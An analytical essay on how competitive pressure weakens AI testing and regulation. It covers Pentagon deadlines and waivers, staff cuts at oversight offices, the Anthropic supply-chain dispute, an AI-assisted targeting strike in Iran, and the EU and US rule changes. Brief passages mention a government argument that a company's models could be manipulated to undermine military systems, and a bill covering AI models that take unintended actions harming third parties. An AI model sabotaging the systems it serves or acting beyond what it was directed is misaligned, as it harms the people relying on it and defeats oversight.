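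Still, a deadline does not guarantee that anything reaches the troops. The seven projects were due to hold their first demonstrations by July 2026. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that the Pentagon missed that date and said nothing about their progress. Testers may have held the projects back, or the schedule may have been unrealistic.

The Pentagon has kept setting ambitious deadlines. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that officials plan to have the new command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programs under one headquarters, operating by October 1, 2027, a year after Hegseth's announcement. The command needs approval from Congress, but the officials in charge wrote that Hegseth could delegate his existing powers if no law passed in time. A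 deadline for opening a headquarters puts less direct pressure on testing than a deadline for fielding a weapon, but it may still add some because the command will need drones.

### What officials can waive

Test and evaluation means formally checking a military system's performance and safety before and after troops receive it. Hegseth listed it among the "blockers" to remove, along with slow contracting and restrictions on sharing data. In a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks". A tester who delays a system therefore has to justify a delay that the department already considers a risk.

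The strategy created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not set by law. The danger of a waiver depends on which requirement it removes. Before software can run on a military network, for example, an official has to authorize it after a security review. Hegseth wants offices to accept each other's authorizations. If the Army has already reviewed a translation program, the Navy gains little by repeating the review for a similar network. But if the Army has tested an image-recognition model over desert and the Navy wants to use it over water, the Navy cannot learn from the Army's results whether the model can distinguish a fishing boat from a patrol boat. An official in a hurry could mistake a Navy test for duplicate work.

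The board cannot waive laws, such as the requirement that major weapons programs undergo operational testing before full production. But much of the protection against faulty military AI comes from department policy, which Hegseth can change without asking Congress. These policies include the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI and Directive 3000.09, which requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force.

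President Trump ordered an update to that directive in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5. He wrote that earlier administrations had slowed AI adoption with undue bureaucracy while competitors used military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". He used this claim about adversaries to justify speed but gave no evidence for it.

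But Trump also ordered more testing. One of the memorandum's four pillars is assurance, which means making AI systems reliable and controllable. He gave officials 120 days to write standard methods for testing AI used in national security, and told them to plan a test range if Congress provides money. Kane and Chaudhry object that he named no office responsible for assurance and directed no funding to it. That is slightly too harsh, because he did say which officials must write the test methods. They also attribute the 30-day target to this memorandum, although it comes from Hegseth's strategy.

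The timing is a bigger problem than the lack of interest in testing. The 30-day target came in January, but the standard test methods were not due until October. Between those dates, officials had to adopt new models quickly without a common way to decide whether they were good enough. They could run their own tests, but two offices might reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

### Who is left to check

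A testing requirement also depends on people who can do the testing or notice that nobody has done it. In 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined two of the offices involved.

In October the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported on "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's program for making its AI safe and trustworthy. A 2022 plan divided the program into 64 tasks, such as developing tools and processes for applying the ethical principles, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. By April 2026, 29 were still unfinished, according to EconoTimes' report on the audit, *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The office that runs the program had filled only three of its 10 authorized posts by February, a figure also given in Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s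 ambitions* (2026). Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was being reorganized.

GAO surveyed ten military organizations about one AI project each. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs once it was in use, and four had not identified any operational risks. These answers give a better idea of what can go wrong than the number of unfinished tasks does, since a missing training course matters less than a missing test for a targeting system. The Marine Corps said that the Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, and the Air Force said that companies' proprietary models revealed too little about their data and algorithms, as Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reported.

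GAO warned against generalizing from ten projects to the 378 or more that the Pentagon had. The survey ran from June to August 2025, months before Hegseth's strategy. The council that coordinates Responsible AI work had stopped meeting in late 2024, under the previous administration, and did not meet again until August 2025. Officials attributed the gap to other work, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide effort to manage AI risks. The strategy therefore did not cause these weaknesses, but it told the military to speed up while they remained.

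A change in the chain of command may make these problems harder to fix. The chief AI office, which runs Responsible AI, used to report to the deputy secretary of defense. Since August 2025 it has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering, who also runs the Barrier Removal Board. When a Responsible AI official asks for more time, the dispute may now go to someone whose job includes removing delays. Similarly, at Windscale, the organization that wanted tritium also ran the reactors. However, the Pentagon has more outside scrutiny than Windscale had, and it accepted both of GAO's recommendations, which were to give the council a charter and to deal with the staff shortage.

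GAO's other audit examined the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees realistic testing of weapons of all kinds. The armed services run most of the tests, and the office reviews their plans and issues independent reports on the results. Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals over poorly tested weapons, including rifles that jammed in Vietnam.

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. GAO's tables show 89 authorized civilian posts before the order, 30 a month later and 45 in January 2026. A letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) gives the starting number as 126. The number of weapons programs the office oversees also fell, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. On GAO's figures, the office had about three programs per civilian post before the cut, nearly six immediately after it and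 almost four by January 2026.

In GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the remaining staff said that they had to cover more programs, some in areas they knew little about, and that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. They also lost access to test data for about two months because Hegseth's order interrupted a support contract. The staff had a reason to stress the damage, since their colleagues had just lost their jobs, but GAO reached a similar conclusion about the office's capacity. GAO also found that some processes had become simpler, and it did not identify a defective weapon that got through because of the cuts.

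Staff were especially worried that the services might avoid some tests by using the "middle tier", a faster route for buying weapons. Only 15 of about 110 middle-tier efforts were on the office's list in February 2026, according to the senator's letter. An AI weapon bought this way could reach troops without the office examining it.

Rivalry is only part of the explanation for the cut. In the Department of Defense's order, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Hegseth wrote that redundant work was hindering rapid deployment. But he also promised to save more than $300 million a year, and the Pentagon later acknowledged that the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, had taken part in the internal review. Even without an adversary in mind, a government could have made the same cut to save money, just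 as a funding deadline pushed the V-22 Osprey's managers to skip tests.

By the end of July 2026, the office had also removed its public annual reports from its website. Terrill (2026) writes in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that members of Congress demanded an explanation for the removal. Without the annual reports, people outside the government will find it harder to tell whether the cuts did any harm.

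### When a supplier refuses

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic shows what can happen when a supplier is more cautious than its military customer. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work, but its contracts still prohibited using its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth's strategy required AI contracts to allow "any lawful use". On February 24, 2026, he gave the company three days to accept that term, according to the court opinion summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). Anthropic refused on February 26. Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk on March 3, and on March 6 the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

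Kane and Chaudhry report that on May 1 the Pentagon increased the number of companies cleared to supply advanced AI models to its most highly classified networks from one to eight. When a military depends on one supplier, that company can stop a use by refusing to support it. With eight suppliers, a company that refuses gives up business and the military can ask another, which is the substitution that race models would predict.

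The case shows that a supplier's caution offers little protection if the customer can replace the supplier. If all eight companies had insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, build its own models or do without. Whether the other companies agreed to what Anthropic had refused depends on their contracts, and the increase does not prove that they did. Nor does it show that the Pentagon planned to use Claude for autonomous killing, since a customer may demand freedom to do something it has no plans to do.

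The government also had a serious argument. Hegseth concluded that Anthropic could not be trusted, and government lawyers argued that the company might manipulate its models to undermine military systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. A commander cannot stop mid-operation to negotiate with a software company. Many people would also rather have an elected government than a private company decide which lawful uses of force are acceptable. Having several suppliers protects the military if any one of them fails, regardless of their contract terms.

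Courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the government could not impose sweeping penalties on Anthropic mainly because the company had criticized the government's views, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). That case concerned one designation, and in September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold another, made under a different law. Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought in November that the court probably would.

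Trump's June memorandum made refusal riskier for every other supplier. It directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to stop the military from using an AI system the military depends on. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year. A company that now prohibits a dangerous use risks losing both that contract and its other national security work. The pressure comes from the government as a customer, but it is more effective because rival companies are ready to take over the work.

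More suppliers also mean more work for testers. If eight companies each released three major models a year, the Pentagon would have to assess two a month, each within 30 days. Kane and Chaudhry write that the Pentagon has not expanded its evaluation facilities or staff to match.

### AI targeting in the Iran war

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026, the day after Anthropic's deadline expired. According to Kane and Chaudhry, US Central Command used Claude through Maven Smart System, a targeting platform made by Palantir, to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They say this was more than double the pace at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. American forces carried out about 13,000 strikes in 38 days.

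One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) described press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, overreliance on AI and warnings that were ignored. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26.

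The causes named in the press would require different remedies. If a database still lists a building by its use ten years ago, software that ranks targets from that database could pass every accuracy test and still recommend a strike on the wrong building. Testing the AI model alone would not reveal the problem, but testing the whole process, including the age of its data, might. If a superior ignored a warning, the failure was mainly one of command. If analysts approved the target because they trusted the software too much, the military should have tested both the software and how people behave when they use it.

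Speed could have contributed to any of these failures. If 50 teams had shared the checking of 1,000 targets over 24 hours, each would have had 72 minutes per target. This is only an illustration, because planners prepare many targets long before a war and may check them then. But a faster system leaves less time to check each target unless the military adds people or starts earlier.

Hegseth's strategy is an unlikely cause of the strike, because he issued it only seven weeks before the war and the Pentagon had established Maven in 2017. The public evidence does not show that fear of falling behind led somebody to drop a check that would have identified the school, which investigators would have to show to blame competition for the deaths in Minab. The Pentagon could help settle the matter by publishing how old the intelligence was, whether Maven had recommended the target, who reviewed it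 and what tests the system had passed for this kind of use.

### The case for speed

Delaying a system to test it can also kill people. Suppose a system that detects incoming drones would save ten soldiers a month, and a proper trial would take three months. Waiting for the trial would then lead to 30 deaths that the system could have prevented. If there is a one in ten chance that the system has a hidden flaw that would kill 200 people, a trial certain to find it would save 20 lives on average, fewer than the delay would lose. If the chance is one in five, the trial would save 40 lives on average and be worth the wait.

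In peacetime, a trial delays an AI system that would save almost nobody yet, so the trial is nearly always worth doing. Hegseth told officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war, which would make them skip some trials they have time for. But the United States was at war seven weeks later, and troops could not have used a system still waiting for approval. The weight officials should give to delay depends on how likely war is in the next few months, which a military can rarely predict.

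The old process was also slower than safety required. Microsoft needed 18 months to make GPT-4 available on the government's top-secret cloud, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). By then, anyone with an internet connection, including an adversary, could use better models. Kane and Chaudhry, who think the Pentagon now tests too little, still call the barriers it removed "long overdue for removal". *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reports that GAO also urged the Pentagon in December 2025 to update its testing policies so that troops would get weapons sooner. Among other practices, GAO favors involving testers early, because engineers can fix a fault more cheaply in a prototype than in a finished weapon.

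Supporters of speed also argue that soldiers learn things in the field that they cannot learn in a laboratory. Hegseth wants operators to try new systems and report problems within days. Supporters usually cite Ukraine, which has used its war with Russia to improve its drones. Learning in the field works well when failures are frequent and easy to see. A pilot notices at once if a drone loses its signal. But an analyst may never learn that a building destroyed hundreds of miles away was not a weapons store, particularly if the only evidence is a satellite image of the ruins. Operators' reports are therefore a poor substitute for testing when a mistake would kill civilians.

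Targeting systems also put civilians abroad at risk, and commanders who count only the lives of their own troops will field such a system earlier than they would if they counted everyone. Trump's memorandum cites precise operations that reduce harm to civilians as a reason to adopt AI, and a good system could well protect civilians better than tired analysts do. A trial could measure whether a particular system does so.

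Engineers who build nuclear plants and other safety-critical systems have to show that the risk of failure stays below an accepted threshold. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West argue that AI companies and some AI safety groups have replaced such methods with vaguer ones, and have used a supposed arms race to justify taking more risk. Khlaaf and West want military AI to meet established standards before anyone relies on it.

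Supporters of stricter testing disagree with supporters of speed mainly about who has to prove what. Hegseth's approach requires testers to justify a delay, while the stricter approach requires developers to show that a system is safe enough to use. That requirement would be excessive for a program that drafts reports, but it makes more sense for one that chooses targets, especially since the strict standards for aircraft and reactors often followed accidents. The Pentagon could apply both approaches by letting office tools through in 30 days and still requiring developers to prove the safety of anything that helps to kill people.

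Testing less does not always give a military an advantage, either. Kane and Chaudhry argue that military advantage depends more on how widely an armed force can use a technology than on who fields it first. Soldiers who do not know when a model fails may learn to ignore it, or may trust it when they should not. The Pentagon originally promoted Responsible AI on similar grounds. GAO notes that the program's purpose was to build trust so that the military would adopt AI faster. If that reasoning is right, spending a year testing a targeting system could lead soldiers to rely on it sooner.

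Paul Scharre argued in 2021 that competition can make military AI less safe even without an arms race in spending. His argument fits these events better than Hegseth's mention of an "AI arms race" does, because the changes since 2025 concern deadlines, waivers and staff, none of which requires a bigger military budget. Scharre also warned of a danger that would remain even if every system worked as designed. If each side speeds up its decisions to act before the other, people may lose the time they need to notice a mistake and stop it, and testing the systems cannot restore that time.

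### What is known about China and Russia

The case for fielding military AI quickly depends partly on how carefully America's rivals test theirs. Rivals that field untested AI may get it sooner, but it may also fail them in battle. If they do test carefully, an American military that skips tests to keep up is responding to shortcuts its rivals are not taking.

Public evidence about China comes mostly from what its officials and military experts write. In a 2021 position paper for the United Nations, the Chinese government called for human control over weapons that use AI. In November 2024, President Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither the paper nor the agreement shows how Chinese forces test a drone or a targeting program.

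In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles and found Chinese military experts describing serious technical obstacles to using AI in war. This makes it less likely that Chinese planners see AI as ready to field without further work. But experts may exaggerate obstacles to get more money for research, and their superiors may decide to go ahead anyway. Hegseth told commanders to move faster even though American experts had also published many warnings about military AI.

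Russia has more recent experience of using new weapons in a large war, and its defense ministry created a department for AI weapons in 2022. The war gives Russian commanders strong reasons to use whatever works and many opportunities to see weapons fail. Outsiders can learn what captured drones contain by examining them, but not what tests the drones passed, who approved them or how often they hit the wrong target.

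Neither country publishes audits of military AI comparable to GAO's. Much of what is publicly known about weak testing comes from the United States because American auditors and members of Congress can demand records and publish what they find, so it does not show that the United States is the most careless of the three. The lack of comparable audits also makes Trump's claim about rivals who ignore human oversight difficult to confirm or refute with public evidence.

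The same uncertainty affects planners in Beijing and Moscow. Until the summer of 2026, they could read the US test office's annual reports and see which American weapons had performed badly. Keeping those results secret may stop them from exploiting the weaknesses. But Chinese officials who can no longer see the results, and who read that American commanders should put speed ahead of concerns about "imperfect alignment", have less reason to believe they can safely wait for their own tests to finish.

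## How governments loosen rules to compete

A government may want every country to test AI strictly and still weaken its own rules, because a country that loosens its rules while its neighbors stay strict can attract companies from them. How tempting this is depends on how much investment would move, who suffers when untested products fail, and where companies need to sell.

### Two governments in numbers

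Suppose countries A and B each decide whether sepsis software needs a clinical trial before hospitals can buy it. If their rules match, each has an AI industry worth 10. If only one waives the trial, companies worth 6 move there. Each waiver also causes harm valued at 8, split equally between patients at home and patients in the other country, whose hospitals import the software.

| | B requires trials | B waives trials |
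|---|---|---|
| A requires trials | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 0, B gets 12 |
| A waives trials | A gets 12, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B requires trials, A gets 10 by requiring them too, or 12 by waiving them (an industry worth 16, minus 4 in harm at home). If B waives trials and A requires them, A loses companies worth 6 and suffers 4 in harm from B's software, which leaves it with 0. If A waives them too, it gets the companies back and ends up with 2. A therefore does better by waiving trials whatever B does. The same is true of B, so each ends up with 2, when each would have had 10 if both had required trials.

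In this example, a government loosens its rule whenever the investment at stake (6) is worth more than the harm at home (4). If companies can't move, a waiver attracts no investment and still causes 4 units of harm at home, so both governments keep the trials. They also keep them if all 8 units of harm fall on the country that grants the waiver. But if all the harm fell on that country and came to only 5, both governments would still waive trials to win or keep investment worth 6, and each would end up 5 worse off than if neither had.

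The result also changes when one market is too large for companies to leave. Suppose most hospitals that buy sepsis software are in A, and A requires a trial for all such software sold there, wherever the maker is based. A company that moves to B still has to run the trial to sell in A. If B waives its own trial, it might therefore attract only companies that never planned to sell in A. Those companies are worth 1 to B, which is less than the 4 in harm to its patients. A also has little reason to waive its trial, since companies can't avoid it by moving.

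This assumes the trial is worth having. Suppose instead that waiving it got useful software to patients sooner, and that each country gained 9 from that. Both would then have 11 if both waived trials, compared with 10 if neither did, and competition would push two overcautious governments toward a better rule.

Economists have modeled this problem for banks. *Competition among regulators and credit market integration* (Dell'Ariccia and Marquez, 2006) examines independent regulators whose countries share a financial market. In the earlier working paper, *Competition Among Regulators* (Marquez and Dell'Ariccia, 2001), each regulator cares about the stability and efficiency of its banking system and about its banks' profits. Because each ignores some of the effects of its rules abroad, competing regulators set lower standards than a single shared regulator would.

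A shared regulator also has a drawback, since it may have to apply one standard to countries with different needs. Dell'Ariccia and Marquez therefore expect countries to accept one when their banks are closely linked, so that each country's rules affect the others more, and when the countries are alike, so that a common standard requires less compromise. European Union members fit this description fairly well, but the United States and China do not.

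Competition between regulators can raise standards as well as lower them, even in banking. A 2019 model by Andreas Haufler and Ulf Maier produces a "race to the top" in bank capital requirements. In the model, a country that tightens its standard shifts some of the risk onto foreign taxpayers, so countries may set standards higher than they would jointly choose. Whether rules end up too lax or too strict depends on how one country's changes affect others.

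### Why Europe delayed its rules

The European Union's AI Act is a single law for all member states, which leaves them little room to undercut each other. But the Union still competes with the United States and China, and in July 2026 it postponed the part of the Act that matters most for sensitive uses, the rules for "high-risk" systems. Those rules require makers to manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and show that the system is accurate enough for its purpose.

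The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) set these dates:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, such as estimating whether a defendant will reoffend | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

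According to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the change took effect on July 27, six days before the first set of duties would have begun.

The official reason was that the technical standards, which tell companies in detail how to comply, and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were both behind schedule. Lawmakers wrote that these delays had made compliance more expensive than expected, and that they were not reducing the level of protection.

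The record supports them on the standards. The European Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed both the original deadline of April 2025 and a later one of August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. A company can comply without a standard, but it then has to decide for itself how to meet the law's general requirements, and it loses the legal presumption that it complies.

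Missing standards would have been a reason for delay even if no other country were developing AI, but supporters also publicly cited competition. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, notes that they talked about "burden reduction" and "protecting Europe's competitiveness". Raposo thinks the Act overregulates and complains that the changes were mostly cosmetic and "only bought" Brussels more time. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) described the measures as supporting companies while keeping the law's main provisions.

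The law also changed what some of the duties cover, which late standards do not explain. Companies used to have to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. They now have to take measures to support that understanding, which is an easier duty to meet. The change matters in a hospital where nurses need to know when a detector is likely to be wrong. Lawmakers also narrowed the definition of a "safety component". A system now has a safety function only if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and features meant solely for convenience or better performance don't count. The maker's own description of the product therefore carries more weight.

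The exemption for products already on sale may do more harm than the delay itself. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the duties begin, it can keep selling the same model afterward without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. A sepsis detector that reaches private hospitals in July 2028 could avoid the new duties for years, while one that arrives in September could not. The July detector would still have to satisfy existing medical device law, but companies have an incentive to launch before the deadline and to avoid redesigning a weak product later. Earlier drafts of the Act had a similar exemption, so competition did not create this incentive, but the delay gives companies more time to use the exemption.

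The same law made the rules stricter in one area. It banned AI systems designed to create sexual images of real people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse, as well as systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. The ban restricts some AI companies' products, which suggests that the government wasn't only trying to please them.

Competition probably explains some of the loosening, particularly the relief for companies, but Europe's delay is weak evidence of a race to the bottom. Europe's next decision will be a better test, because if the standards are ready in 2027, lawmakers will not be able to cite unfinished standards as a reason to postpone the duties again.

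### The US order against state laws

In May 2025, the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes how supporters warned that the country would lose the AI race to China without it. According to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

President Trump tried again on December 11, 2025, with an executive order. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported his reason: with trillions of dollars going into the industry, letting states clutter the field with rules was too risky in the race with China. The order had several parts:

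- The attorney general had to set up a task force to challenge state laws that were more than "minimally burdensome".
- The Commerce Department had to list problematic state laws.
- States with such laws could lose some federal money for broadband and other programs.
- White House advisers had to draft a national law that would override conflicting state laws.

The White House said it would not target laws against fraud or laws that protect consumers and children. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so the order could work only through lawsuits, money or Congress.

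The administration's order largely failed to deter states from regulating AI. State lawmakers introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and Republicans wrote some of them. California's law on the most advanced models, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. New York passed a similar law. Illinois legislators went further and voted almost unanimously to make developers hire independent auditors. By mid-June, ABC News had found no sign that the administration had taken a state to court under the order or withheld money.

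Colorado is the main exception. Its 2024 law would have required companies to assess and reduce the risk that AI discriminates against people in decisions about jobs, loans and other important matters. In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, and the Justice Department joined the case, according to Addicting Info. ABC News may not have counted the case because xAI brought it. A month later, Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one.

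Under the new law, which takes effect in January 2027, a company must tell people when AI plays a material part in an important decision about them. If it refuses someone a loan, for example, it must explain why within 30 days, and the applicant can ask for a human review where that is "commercially reasonable". Through 2029, companies get a chance to fix violations before they pay a penalty. Individuals can't sue. The main loss is prevention, because the old law would have made companies look for discrimination before it hurt anyone, while the new one mostly helps people after a decision has gone against them.

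It is hard to say how much of this change came from federal pressure. Industry had criticized the 2024 law heavily, and Colorado had already delayed it. The Justice Department also argued in court, on grounds unrelated to competition with China, that the law was unconstitutional because preventing unequal outcomes would effectively force companies to consider race and sex.

Competition for industry restrained state regulation of AI before Trump's order. According to ABC News, several governors vetoed or blocked earlier, broader AI bills because they thought the bills would hold back the industry. Legislators then proposed more targeted ones. This fits the two-government example better than the executive order does, since a governor can lose a company to a neighboring state.

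The administration continued to press against state AI laws after June. The Federal Trade Commission proposed to warn companies that they might be deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with laws such as Colorado's, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. A company could then face federal action for complying with a state law. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) pointed out that the administration was still naming Colorado's original law in July, although the state had repealed it.

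Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reported that in August the Justice Department sided with xAI in another lawsuit, which challenges Minnesota's ban on AI that creates fake nude images. Europe had banned similar systems a month earlier, in the same law that loosened its other rules. Competition with China is a poor explanation for the American position, because no country gains a strategic advantage from such images.

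### The bills before Congress

Congress can preempt, or override, state laws, which an executive order can't do. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed doing so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their draft would have overridden state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal plan yet for the safety of advanced AI, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good.

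The case for preemption is reasonable. If each of the 50 states required a different safety report, developers would pay for 50 reports without necessarily making their models safer. A state with a large market can also end up setting rules for people who never voted for its legislators. Obernolte said a national law would give developers "clear rules of the road".

By December 4, 2026, Congress had three serious bills on advanced AI, and none of them would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, called this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, but they differ in how they would do it:

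| Bill | Who tests the models | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, applied before a model is used even internally |

The SAFE AI Act deals most directly with race dynamics. It would let the government limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, or how many resources go into developing them. This resembles the common rule in Gan's model, where all companies slow down together and none falls behind the others. The bill would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that hurt third parties, so they would bear some of the harm they now impose on others. However, the bill has only one Republican backer,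 and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it passed.

A national minimum that leaves stronger state laws in place also avoids part of the drawback of centralized regulation in Dell'Ariccia and Marquez's model. It stops states from competing by weakening their rules below that minimum, while a state whose voters want more protection can still provide it. However, companies may have to follow several sets of rules.

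None of the bills had become law by early December, so they show a change in what politicians propose but do not yet bind developers. The administration moved in the same direction. Bullock traces its new interest in national security risks to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's unprecedented hacking abilities. Hashim and colleagues report that by December a White House task force had told leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the year.

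Rules for the most advanced models were therefore getting stricter in the United States while Colorado and Europe were easing or delaying rules for AI used in decisions about loans, jobs and medical care. One possible reason is that officials give full weight to a catastrophe at home because it could hurt anyone, including their own voters. They may undercount the harm from a biased lending program, which affects people one at a time, many of whom never learn why the bank refused them. In the two-government example, the harm a government notices may be well below 4 even when the real harm is 8.

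### How strict rules spread

Markets can also push standards up. The political scientist David Vogel described this in 1995, using car exhaust as an example. In 1970, Congress allowed California to set stricter emission standards than the rest of the country. In 1990, it raised the national standards to California's level and again let California set stricter ones. By 1994, twelve eastern states wanted to adopt the new California rules. Vogel called this the California effect, and the legal scholar Anu Bradford later described a similar "Brussels effect" for European rules.

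A strict rule can spread because other governments copy it, as in the case of car exhaust, or because companies find it cheaper to sell one compliant product everywhere. Bradford lists five conditions for the second kind of spread:

1. The market is too large for companies to give up.
2. Its government is able to enforce the rule.
3. Its lawmakers want strict rules.
4. Companies cannot escape the rule by moving the activity elsewhere.
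5. Making separate versions for different markets costs more than making one.

Josephson, in *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence*, used these conditions to estimate which kinds of AI rules would spread from California through companies' own choices. The estimates date from when the European AI Act was still a proposal:

| What California regulates | Chance that companies follow the rule elsewhere |
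|---|---|
| Models trained on Californians' personal data | About 80% |
| Models trained with more than a set amount of computing power | About 20% |
| Uses of AI, according to their risk, as in the European proposal | About 80% |

Rules on training data score high because developers cannot easily tell which of the billions of pages in a dataset came from Californians. Developers also use the data from the start, so making a separate version for California would mean training a second model at great expense. A rule based on computing power would be easier to avoid, because a company could save a copy of the model before training reached the limit and sell that copy in California. Josephson also saw little public demand for regulating large models.

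That last judgment has not held up well. California now regulates the developers of the largest models, and Illinois legislators built on its law and New York's. Josephson's estimates did not cover this kind of spread, in which states copy each other's laws. Safety policies may also spread through the market, since anyone in the world can read them once they are published online. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, identified signs of an emerging consensus around publishing such policies, even though the federal government opposes state laws.

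For sensitive uses, the condition about separate versions matters most. If European law leads a company to correct a fault in its sepsis detector, the company will probably sell the corrected version everywhere, because it has little reason to maintain a worse one. But it could easily limit detailed logs, human review and staff training to European hospitals. Safety improvements built into a model are therefore more likely to spread than safeguards that depend on how people use it. Josephson's figure of 80 percent for risk-based rules may be too high for some of the protections that matter most to patients and defendants.

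Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold are more pessimistic about strict rules spreading. In *AI regulation* (2025), they treat regulation as a game with several moves. A government first decides whether to regulate. If it does, companies comply or evade the rule, for example by serving customers from abroad. The government then steps up enforcement against evasion or tolerates it, and companies facing tough enforcement can still leave the market. The result may be no regulation, compliance, partial evasion or withdrawal.

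Internationally, they see four possible outcomes:

- Countries keep different rules and tolerate some evasion.
- Governments agree on common rules.
- One large market's rules become the standard for everyone.
- Rules diverge so far that companies build separate products or abandon some markets.

Apple's worldwide switch to USB-C chargers after a European mandate is an example of the third outcome. Lancieri and colleagues doubt that AI will follow the same pattern, at least in the short to medium term, because governments see it as a matter of national security and industrial policy. They point out that Meta and Apple delayed or avoided launching some AI models in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. Europeans went without the products, and the rules did not improve anything elsewhere. Lancieri and colleagues expect governments to insist on their own rules where strategic interests are at stake,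 and to cooperate where the benefits are clear.

They also warn that countries could converge on weak rules if companies persuade enough governments that regulation would drive AI away. They think the French developer Mistral has partly succeeded in influencing European regulation this way. The threat of leaving may be enough to weaken a rule, even if the company never moves.

### "China will not wait"

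American officials and companies use China as a reason to avoid rules at home. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry", and that authoritarian regimes were using AI to strengthen their militaries and surveillance. A month later, OpenAI told the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". Abiri cites these statements as examples of the argument that the country must outrun its rivals and should therefore remove any rule that might slow its developers.

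This argument holds only if China is unwilling to slow down, American rules slow American developers enough to matter, and the resulting loss is worse than the accidents the rules would prevent. People who make the argument often also suggest, wrongly, that Chinese developers face no comparable rules.

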